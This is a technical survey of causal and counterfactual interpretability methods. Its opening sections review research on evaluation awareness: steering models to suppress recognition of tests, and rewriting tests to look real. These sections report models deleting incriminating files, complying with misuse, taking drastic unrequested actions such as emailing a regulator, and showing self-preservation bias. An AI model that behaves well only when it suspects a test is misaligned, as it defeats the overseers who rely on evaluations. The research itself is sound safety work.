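On the synthetic temptations, steering along every direction reduced voiced awareness, but most directions produced misaligned actions in at most 5 percent of cases. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced voiced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the activations is unlikely to explain the increase in misaligned actions by itself.

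However, Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the chosen features, while the four directions from contrasting prompts had different lengths, so no random direction matched those four exactly. The researchers also adjusted the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output. The 8 to 9 percent figure is the highest of 14 results and represents eight or nine responses to 100 prompts.

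In one of those cases, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With the edit, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the edited model also skipped the reasoning that normally precedes such an action, and Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may simply have made it reason less well.

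An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same edits than the final version did. In some cases it took misaligned actions more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which the final version never did. Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's behaviour partly through evaluation awareness and partly in ways that did not depend on it.

### The repeats of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extended the experiment to tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the main result, a modest increase in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The edited model cooperated more with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on the other tests changed little. According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced voiced awareness but had less effect on unspoken awareness. If so, the edit was incomplete,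 and the results may underestimate how much awareness affects behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a public summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. The edited model cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little, and it still behaved better than unedited Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations also largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour so far.

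### A model with a known answer

Anthropic could not check its estimates because nobody knows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in ordinary use, so they knew how it would act if it did not think it was being tested.

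The model was first trained on documents that described this habit and stated that a particular cue always means a test. It was then trained to write type hints in test settings. When a prompt contains the cue, the correct counterfactual is the code the model would write in ordinary use, which has fewer type hints.

Steering away from evaluation awareness made the model act as it did in ordinary use, even with the cue present. Hua and colleagues had computed the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't have captured the new habit of writing type hints. This rules out the simplest way the edit could have worked for the wrong reason. But writing type hints involves neither temptation nor harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would also weaken a model's caution.

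*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of edit on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Suppressing awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while steering toward awareness lowered it from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, so awareness can evidently change this model's answers. There may have been little awareness to suppress, since words suggesting it appeared in only 0.8 percent of the unedited responses.

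*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model, built from Qwen3.5-27B, that outputs a special marker when it takes a prompt for a test but does not mention the test in words. The marker provides a known answer about whether the model recognized a test, so researchers could use it to check whether an edit removes the recognition or only the remarks about it.

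### Suspicion and fiction

Like other linear edits, steering can change more than the intended concept. A model asked to process a forged invoice should notice that the invoice looks fake, even outside a test. If steering also removes this suspicion, the model will become more compliant, and a researcher may wrongly attribute the change to reduced evaluation awareness.

Anthropic considered a version of this objection, in which a direction combines awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought it unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to encode ethics. This reply doesn't address directions that combine awareness with suspicion or fiction. Anthropic names two directions that, when suppressed, increased several kinds of misconduct in longer simulated conversations. One was the feature for "fake or suspicious content", which also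 promotes the word "fraud", and the other came from contrasting a fictional scenario with a real one.

The Opus 4.6 card also raises the possibility that the model recognizes misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do this in real use too. Mowshowitz says this should not be hard to check. One way would be to apply the edit while the model responds to real harmful requests. If compliance rises by as much as it did in the tests, the model's refusals in the tests were not due to being tested.

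Measuring evaluation awareness after an edit isn't enough to establish what the edited direction represents, because directions with quite different labels can have similar effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b along features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering along features related to scheming.

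### Making the test look real

The other approach changes the model's input without altering the model. Many of these tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may suspect it is being tested because of the environment, such as an implausible tool, or because of the task itself.

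The researchers improved the test environment by imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model then correctly distinguished simulated sessions from real ones only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models could still recognize the simulation when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of these cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so they couldn't determine whether awareness of the test had prevented it.

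In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the simulator real system prompts, tools and code. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one test and one real session and asked which was real. The judge picked the test 4.6 percent of the time before the change and 32.8 percent after it. The tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to cheat on a programming task, and its rate of cheating did not change significantly.

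The same real materials helped little when the scenario threatened a model with shutdown. At first, the judge picked almost none of these tests as real. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the share picked as real to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3 percent.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) automates the rewriting. Before the simulator takes each action, a copy of the tested model criticizes the draft action, the simulator revises it, and the copy helps choose the version that looks most like real use. In the table, the first pair of columns shows how often a judge mistook the test for the real session. The other columns show average judge scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after 11 rounds of revision.

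| Tested model | Realism, before | after | Voiced awareness, before | after | Concerning behaviour, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 83 | 24 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 35 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 11 | 19 | under 1 | 14 | 16 |

The realism figures warrant some caution because the judge was another copy of the model that guided the revisions. Voiced awareness is a more independent check, since a different model scored it. The increase in concerning behaviour is within the noise for Opus 4.7 but not for the other two models.

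### When the rewrite changes the temptation

Like other rewrites, these had side effects, so Haiku and Sonnet may not have behaved worse only because they no longer suspected a test. In a related experiment on four models, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the revised tests were longer and more gradual, and that they placed harmful requests inside routine work instead of stating them openly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often went along with such requests, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning.

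GPT-5.5 changed in the other direction, and its score fell. Much of its concerning behaviour in the original tests was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. These tests combined evidence of wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic versions didn't recreate that combination, and GPT-5.5 reported the problem through normal channels instead, so its lower score is not evidence about evaluation awareness.

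Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how closely each test followed its original instructions. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour still dropped in the tests that stayed close to their instructions, so even a high score doesn't guarantee that the temptation stayed the same.

### Starting from real conversations

Researchers can avoid inventing a scenario by starting from a conversation that really took place. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to this use of their data, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each conversation was a test:

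| Source | Judged to be a test | Awareness voiced in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |

The method also makes predictions that developers can check after release. Across several GPT-5 models, it correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases where the rate changed substantially. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13. The method's predictions of the rates themselves were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software closely enough.

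Like matching, this approach relies on existing texts and is limited by what they contain. Users rarely give a chatbot the chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Comparing these conversations with traditional tests also doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the tasks differ too.

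*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a compromise in which a simulator continues a real session towards the behaviour under study. To check whether the continuation has made the session less realistic, the researchers have a judge compare the original and continued sessions with other real sessions. A third of those other sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

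### How much awareness to remove

Steering leaves the scenario's text unchanged, so it is better suited to cases where the temptation itself reveals that the scenario is a test. But removing all evaluation awareness may be the wrong goal because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a suspicious task would also look suspicious in real use. When Kissane and colleagues gave real harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, about 1 percent of each model's replies expressed suspicion of a test. A judge model also labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

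Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it would suspect a test in 30 percent of similar situations in real use, it would misbehave in 0.7 × 10 = 7 percent of them. A test that it always recognizes gives a rate of 0 percent, and editing its activations to remove all suspicion, without changing anything else, gives 10 percent. A rewritten test gives the correct 7 percent if it preserves the temptation to misbehave and arouses suspicion exactly as often as the real situation would. Researchers need records of real use to match that frequency, and these may not exist for the most dangerous situations.

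## Linear edits combined with generative models

Linear edits can produce off-distribution activations, as AlterRep may at a scale of 4. A model's response to such activations may reveal little about how it normally uses a concept. Several groups have therefore combined linear edits with generative models, which can turn an edited vector into text, show what an edited model would have written, or replace the vector with a more realistic one.

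### When an unrealistic vector matters

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case to show why unrealistic vectors are hard to avoid. Suppose the real vectors for a concept fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. The paper proves that swapping coordinates between points in a region will eventually produce a point outside it, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. It also examines three common kinds of edit in language models: adding the difference between two class averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between two texts. In all three, the edited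 vectors differed more from real vectors than two samples of real vectors differed from each other.

An edited activation may differ from those produced by real inputs without the difference mattering. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h has no effect on later computation. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. They call divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all real inputs. The edit may then produce the expected answer through a computation that the model does not normally perform.

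Their example is a network with three units, which receive a representation (a, b, c, d):

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network predicts class A if the sum of the units is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two real vectors. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B vector should turn it into an A:

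| Representation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Real A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the expected answer. But for the first B vector, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every real vector. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly count this as evidence of how the network recognizes class A.

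As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions to swap between two texts by checking whether the swap produces the expected output. The term is

L = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

where ĥ is the edited vector and c is the average of real vectors that already have the desired concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small weight on this term brought the edited vectors closer to real ones without making the edits less successful. On a small synthetic task, training with a version of the term alone reduced the distance between edited and real vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set.

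However, an average of real vectors can be unrealistic. In the three-unit network, the two A vectors average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero for this vector, so the network would not classify it as an A. The term also penalizes harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance does not guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

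Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off after an edit showed whether the edit had depended on them. The experiments covered about 1.4 million edits on tasks where the model chose a verb that agreed with its subject or a pronoun that matched a person's gender.

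Among edits that gave the expected answer, distance from the nearest real vector poorly predicted which ones relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, so edits that worked for the wrong reason tended to lie closer to real vectors than those that worked for the right one. Searching for an effective edit made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with easily detectable planted pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers during the search cut this share from nearly all to under 5 percent.

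Their own test reruns the model after the edit, keeping each later neuron within the range it has on real inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

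In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring, although the test could have missed unusual combinations. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for verb agreement in one setting, where Liu and Chen barred the search from using the most obvious directions.

### Turning an edited vector back into text

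A researcher can avoid feeding an unrealistic vector to the model by finding a text that corresponds to it. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, do this for short biographies from the web:

1. Encode a biography as a single vector.
2. Edit the vector linearly to change or erase the person's gender.
3. Have an inversion model, trained to reconstruct texts from their vectors, write a text for the edited vector.

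The inversion model generates a first guess, encodes it, compares the result with the target vector, and revises the guess, here up to 20 times. Any model can then process the finished text and compute its own activations.

Avitan and colleagues used LEACE for erasure and MiMiC to change gender. MiMiC gives the vectors of one class the same mean and covariance as those of the other. In one dimension, suppose the men's biographies have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the women's have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. A man's biography at 3 is one standard deviation above the men's mean, so MiMiC moves it to 1, which is one standard deviation above the women's mean. A stronger version, MiMiC+, pushes the vector further in the same direction.

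The edits usually changed the gender that readers perceived. After MiMiC, annotators judged 86 percent of the men's biographies to be about women, compared with 10 percent before. For the women's biographies, the share judged to be about men rose from 3 to 82 percent.

Pronouns and names changed as expected, but so did other words. To separate the edit's effects from the inversion model's, the researchers compared word frequencies with those in biographies inverted without an edit. Changing men to women made "domestic" and "maternal" more common and "hardware", "enterprise" and "prof" less common. Changing women to men made "developer" more common and "classrooms" less common. When male doctors were changed to women, "Dr." often became "Ms." In one example, a Florida lawyer became a woman whose practice areas included family law, and MiMiC+ added child custody.

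Avitan and colleagues see these changes as evidence that language models encode subtle cues correlated with gender. But MiMiC matches every average that differs between the two groups, so it would produce some of these changes from any representation that also encodes profession. If nursing is more common among the women in the dataset than among the men, MiMiC moves every man's vector somewhat towards nursing. The texts are valuable for showing what the edit changed, but they are not counterfactuals in which only gender differs. As with LIBERTy's CVs, whether a new profession belongs in the counterfactual depends on the causal graph.

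After erasure with LEACE, annotators judged 66 percent of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 11 percent, and only 8 percent to be unclear. Biographies usually indicate a person's gender, so the inversion model probably had few ways to write one that did not. Erasing number from the subject of an English sentence poses the same difficulty.

The inversion model also makes mistakes, such as changing dates and places. A classifier of professions was 86.4 percent accurate when trained on the original biographies, but 81.5 percent accurate when trained on versions that had gone through inversion without an edit, so inversion apparently loses some relevant detail. The texts were short, at no more than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

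Despite these errors, the new biographies were useful as extra training data. Adding the MiMiC+ versions reduced the classifier's gender gap, a measure of how unequally it recognizes the professions of men and women, from 14.3 to 10.6 points. Deleting words that indicate gender reduced it to 11.2, and adding the versions made with ordinary MiMiC, a weaker edit, reduced it to 12.1.

### What an edited model would have written

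A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities. If a researcher edits the model and generates a new text, the text may differ from the original because of the edit or because of new random choices. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate these two causes by holding the randomness fixed, which produces a structural counterfactual.

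They use a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each possible next word i a score sᵢ. The procedure adds random noise to each score, drawn independently from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total. This selects each word with exactly the probability the model assigns to it:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

After editing the model, the researchers compute new scores and add the same noise.

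Suppose the only possible words are "he", "she" and "they", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. An edit then exchanges the scores of "he" and "she". Here are two possible draws of the noise, with all numbers in the order "he", "she", "they":

| Noise | Original totals | Original word | Totals after the edit | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.3, 1.8, 0.5 | he | 1.3, 2.8, 0.5 | she |
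| 1.9, 0.1, −0.4 | 3.9, 1.1, −0.4 | he | 2.9, 2.1, −0.4 | he |

The noise behind an existing text is unknown, but an algorithm can draw noise that fits the words the model produced. If the model produced "he", the algorithm draws a total for "he" from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). It then draws lower totals for the other words and subtracts the original scores from the totals to recover the noise. In this example, over many draws, "he" would become "she" 59 percent of the time, stay "he" 37 percent, and become "they" 4 percent.

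To look for side effects, Ravfogel and colleagues had GPT2-XL and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia. The sentences generally had nothing to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left the continuations almost unchanged. The most precise method was MEMIT, which changes a fact stored in a model's weights, but the continuations before and after the edit still differed by 10 to 15 percent. An edit that changed the location of koalas from Australia to New Zealand also changed the location of a species from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Steering for gender with MiMiC had larger side effects. In a separate test on biographies, it changed a professor's department from education to microbiology.

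After the researchers used MEMIT to change the Louvre's location in the model from Paris to Rome, 55 percent of 75 counterfactual texts about the museum placed it in Rome, while the rest still mentioned Paris. A few of the prompts already contained "Paris", which may explain some of these. Other details also changed. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, but in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

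These differences in wording can exaggerate how much an edit changes the model. Once one word differs, every later word has a different context, so a small change in probability can lead to a very different text. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if the counterfactual gains a word early, later words no longer line up with the noise that made them likely to be chosen. The method therefore reveals side effects but does not measure their size precisely, and it does not make the edited activations more realistic.

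### Is there any noise to hold fixed?

Other ways of choosing words give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a program could divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, with each segment's length equal to the word's probability, and choose the word whose segment contains a random point. If the segments are in the order "he", "she", "they", the edit in the example never turns "he" into "they". If the order is "she", "they", "he", it does so 14 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent with the Gumbel method. We can't determine which answer is right from the model's outputs alone.

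Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice with a classic theory of decisions, in which a person picks the option with the highest score after independent noise is added to each. They show that if a language model's words are selected this way, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. Their method also has counterfactual stability, which means a word can replace the original only if the edit multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original's.

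Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that trying to recover the hidden noise behind a model's reply treats a random system as deterministic. Beckers considers the randomness a basic part of the model, with no hidden noise to recover. To find out what the model might have written in reply to a different prompt, researchers can run it on that prompt and ignore the original reply. Computers do generate random numbers deterministically, sometimes starting from the time of day, but Beckers argues that such details are not part of what people mean by the model. Running the model again also requires no access to its internals.

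Beckers regards counterfactual stability as an optional preference for similar outputs, useful for some comparisons but unhelpful when a researcher wants a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer. The Gumbel method also changes probabilities in ways that stability does not require. In one example, a model gives two possible answers to a new prompt with probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. The Gumbel method changes these to 35 and 65 percent based on the original answer, although that answer provides no reason to favour either one.

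Beckers discusses changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model for future work. If the argument extends to edited models, the counterfactual for "he" is a fresh draw, with a 67 percent chance of "she", 24 percent of "he" and 9 percent of "they". Averaging the Gumbel counterfactuals over all original outputs gives these same probabilities, so the dispute matters only for individual texts, not for average effects. Fixing the noise is a useful control for individual texts whether or not Beckers is right, because an edit that does nothing then returns an identical text. A fresh draw would usually return a different text and make the edit appear to have side effects.

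### Correcting vectors with a diffusion model

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to make the edited vectors themselves more realistic. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. During training, they mixed each real activation a with random noise ε:

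z = (1 − t)a + tε

The noise level t runs from 0 (a clean activation) to 1 (pure noise). The diffusion model learned to predict ε − a, the direction from the activation a to the noise ε. Taking small steps in the opposite direction turns noise into a realistic activation.

One method corrects an edited vector by mixing it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5) and then using a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise obscures the vector's details, and the model replaces them with details typical of real activations. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but loses more of the original information.

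The diffusion models trained for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had up to 3.3 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. Once trained, a diffusion model can correct many different edits at the same layer, and it doesn't need concept labels. Each 60-fold increase in computation halved the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum.

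The statistical distance between generated and real activations is larger than the distance between two sets of real activations, although Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. For the smaller Llama model, the two distances were 0.53 and 0.22. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they were 5.93 and 2.60. Sparse autoencoder reconstructions were even farther from real activations, at 1.99 for the smaller model and 6.91 for the larger one.

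At the same level of fluency, corrected steering edits expressed the intended concept more strongly than uncorrected ones, whether the concept was positive sentiment, a sparse autoencoder feature or a personality trait. In one example, an uncorrected edit made the model keep repeating a phrase about "the determination of the method", while the corrected edit produced a readable sentence about official testing methods. Correction helped most with strong edits, but there was still a trade-off between expressing the concept strongly and writing fluently. In the published examples of an "evil" personality, Luo and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected edits at a fluency score of just 34 out of 100.

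These tests measure how well the method controls a model's writing, not how accurately it estimates the effect of a concept. They also don't show whether the correction preserves other concepts. It may not, because a model of typical activations also learns typical correlations. If most nurses in its training texts are women, and a researcher edits a vector to describe a male nurse, the correction might weaken either concept in the vector, even though the right counterfactual is sometimes an unusual case. Liu and Chen's results suggest a further problem, since a vector can look realistic at the edited layer and still activate a hidden pathway in later layers.

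### Editing compared with prompting

Prompting is the simplest method if the aim is only to change what a model writes. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used it as a baseline for several kinds of activation edit. The paper tested four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 210 open-ended prompts. The edits were meant to make the models mention one of ten topics, such as coffee, yoga or San Francisco, in a 30-token continuation. An edit counted as successful if the topic's name appeared. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated well with people's, at 0.71 to 0.94.

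The edits used linear probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens converts an activation into scores for possible next words, so a researcher can raise the score of a word such as "yoga" and convert the result back into an activation. The tuned lens adds a learned adjustment to this conversion.

On these simple topics, the lenses offered the best trade-off between success and coherence among the edits. They succeeded about 50 to 60 percent of the time while keeping coherence within one point of its normal average. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders generally required larger changes to the activations to succeed, and damaged the text more at the same success rate. None of these methods matched prompting. At high strengths, every kind of edit made the generated text repetitive.

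The probes did poorly even though they identified the topic with 100 percent accuracy in both the training and test sentences. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had often learned features that merely correlated with the topic in those sentences. Prompting again generally did best on three harder tasks (producing religious references, gendered language and French), and no kind of edit was reliable across models.

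The way Bhalla and colleagues measured success favours the lenses, because the logit lens, like Khorasani and colleagues' edit, works back from the word the researcher wants. The lens edits were also nearly at right angles to the sparse autoencoder edits, even when both succeeded. Making a model write "yoga" is therefore weak evidence that an edit matches the direction the model uses for the concept. Prompting provides no evidence about that direction, but it produces coherent text with the desired content and requires no labels, training or access to activations.

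## What each method costs in one audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how ten concepts affect a classifier's predictions on 1,000 texts. One counterfactual for each text and concept makes 10,000. Each text has about 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens. LIBERTy (Toker et al.) reports similar average lengths of 311 to 351 words for its texts. The classifier is a BERT model with 110 million parameters, and the auditor has another 2,000 texts for fitting probes, training encoders or finding matches.

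### Computing

A model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it processes. Processing the 1,000 texts once therefore takes about 44 trillion multiplications, or just over two seconds on a graphics processor that sustains 20 trillion per second. One such pass over the texts is a convenient unit for comparing the methods.

For a linear edit, collecting activations from the 2,000 training texts takes two passes. Running the audited texts takes a third, which also produces the original predictions. If the edit is in layer 6 of 12, only the upper half of the model has to run again, so ten concepts add five passes. The total is eight passes, or about 18 seconds. An edit in the last layer would take less time, because only the final classification step has to run again.

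Fitting the edit adds almost no computation. For n texts, each represented by a vector of d coordinates, LEACE takes about nd² multiplications to compute the covariances and some multiple of d³ to compute the whitening matrix. For n = 2,000 and d = 768, nd² is 1.2 billion and d³ is 0.45 billion. The whitening matrix doesn't depend on the concept, so it only has to be computed once for all ten concepts.

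INLP instead trains a series of classifiers, and each sweep through the training data takes about 2 × n × d multiplications. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds per concept, with at most 1,000 sweeps per round. At those settings, ten concepts would take at most 307 billion multiplications, less than 1 percent of a single pass. Their probes' accuracy fell to chance after four or five rounds, so about half of the rounds were unnecessary.

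Probing a larger model takes more labelled texts because its vectors have more coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and only 2,000 training texts, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. The auditor then needs more labelled texts or a penalty that discourages overfitting.

CausaLM takes much more computing because it trains a separate encoder for every concept. Training on a text takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it, since the error signal also has to travel back through the model. The original experiments used five epochs, or complete runs through the training data. With 2,000 texts, that would take 30 passes. Training the new classifier adds two passes if the encoder stays frozen, as in the version by Abraham and colleagues, and processing the audited texts adds one more. That makes 33 passes per concept, or 330 for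 ten concepts. The original classifier's predictions bring the total to 331, or about 12 minutes.

That is about 40 times as much as the linear edit, but would still cost less than a dollar on a processor rented at $2 an hour. The difference matters more for large models. With 8 billion parameters, the linear edit would take about 20 minutes and CausaLM about 15 hours. Training a model of that size with a standard method also takes roughly 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 to run it. This estimate doesn't include the repeated training runs CausaLM needs if the auditor wants to measure how much two classifiers differ by chance.

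### Rewriting by a language model

The 10,000 rewrites contain about 4 million output tokens. If the instructions take 200 tokens and each prompt includes the original text, the language model also reads 6 million input tokens. Prices vary by model and change often, but the calculation is simple:

cost = 4 × output price + 6 × input price

with both prices per million tokens. At an example rate of $10 for output and $2.50 for input, the rewrites cost $55. Rewriting every text back, as RATE requires, doubles this to $110. At the rate Reber and colleagues paid for their movie reviews, 10,000 rewrites of texts of that length would cost only $12.

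Adding three worked examples to the prompt, each with an original and a rewritten text, increases the input to 30 million tokens and the total cost to $115. Using a language model that reasons before answering can also raise the cost, because providers usually charge for reasoning tokens as output. At the example rate, 1,000 reasoning tokens per rewrite would add $100.

The classifier must also score the rewrites. This takes 11 passes with one rewrite per text and concept, including one pass for the originals. RATE takes 20 passes, with none for the originals because it doesn't need their scores.

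### How much faster is matching?

Gat and colleagues describe matching as up to 1,000 times faster than generation. They timed both on texts of 50 tokens, in seconds:

| Method | One text | 100 texts | 100 texts, ten counterfactuals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with three examples | 2.52 | 252.3 | 298.3 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 2.45 | 245.3 | 295.3 |
| T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.84 | 84 | 102.2 |
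| Matching on predicted labels | 0.86 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Learned matching | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Learned matching was about 80 times faster than ChatGPT for a single text and just over 900 times faster for 100 texts. Much of this difference arises because matching processed the texts together, while ChatGPT apparently handled them one after another. An auditor can send many requests to a language model at once, so the larger ratio overstates the delay in practice.

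At 2.45 seconds each, 10,000 rewrites would take nearly seven hours if run one at a time. The audit's texts are eight times as long as those in the test, so the rewrites could take up to 54 hours, but sending 100 requests at a time would reduce that to about half an hour. These timings are from 2023, and current models may be faster or slower.

The timings also leave out the time needed to train the matching encoder. Gat and colleagues trained one for each concept, using up to ten ChatGPT rewrites of each training text. In the audit, even one rewrite per training text for each concept would mean 20,000 rewrites, twice as many as rewriting the audited texts directly. Their approach would therefore save money only with a larger audit or a smaller training set.

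The encoder in LIBERTy's best matching method learns only to predict the outcome, so it needs no rewrites, and the same encoder serves all ten concepts. Training it for five epochs would take 30 passes if it were the size of BERT. Encoding all 3,000 texts and running the classifier on them would add six passes. Comparing every audited text with every candidate takes only about 1.5 billion multiplications.

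### Paying for labels, edits and checks

For most of these methods, human labour costs far more than computing. To label CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid each worker 35 cents per batch of ten examples and had five workers judge each example. If an example is one judgement about one concept, labelling 2,000 texts for ten concepts would cost $3,500. Using one worker per label would reduce this to $700 but would make it impossible to detect disagreement between workers.

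At CEBaB's rate of 25 cents per edit, having people rewrite the 10,000 texts would cost $2,500. CEBaB was similar in size, with 183 workers making nearly 12,800 edits, but its restaurant reviews were short. If a 300-word text takes five minutes to edit, the audit would take 833 hours, about five months for one full-time editor, and $2,500 would pay only $3 an hour. CEBaB's rates are therefore a lower limit for all the human work in this audit.

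Checking is a further expense. An auditor could examine 100 rewritten texts per concept, which would give the fault rate to within about 6 percentage points if 10 percent of the rewrites are faulty. Judging all ten concepts in each sampled text, to catch unwanted changes as well as missed ones, would cost $1,750 with five workers, over 30 times the price of generating the rewrites.

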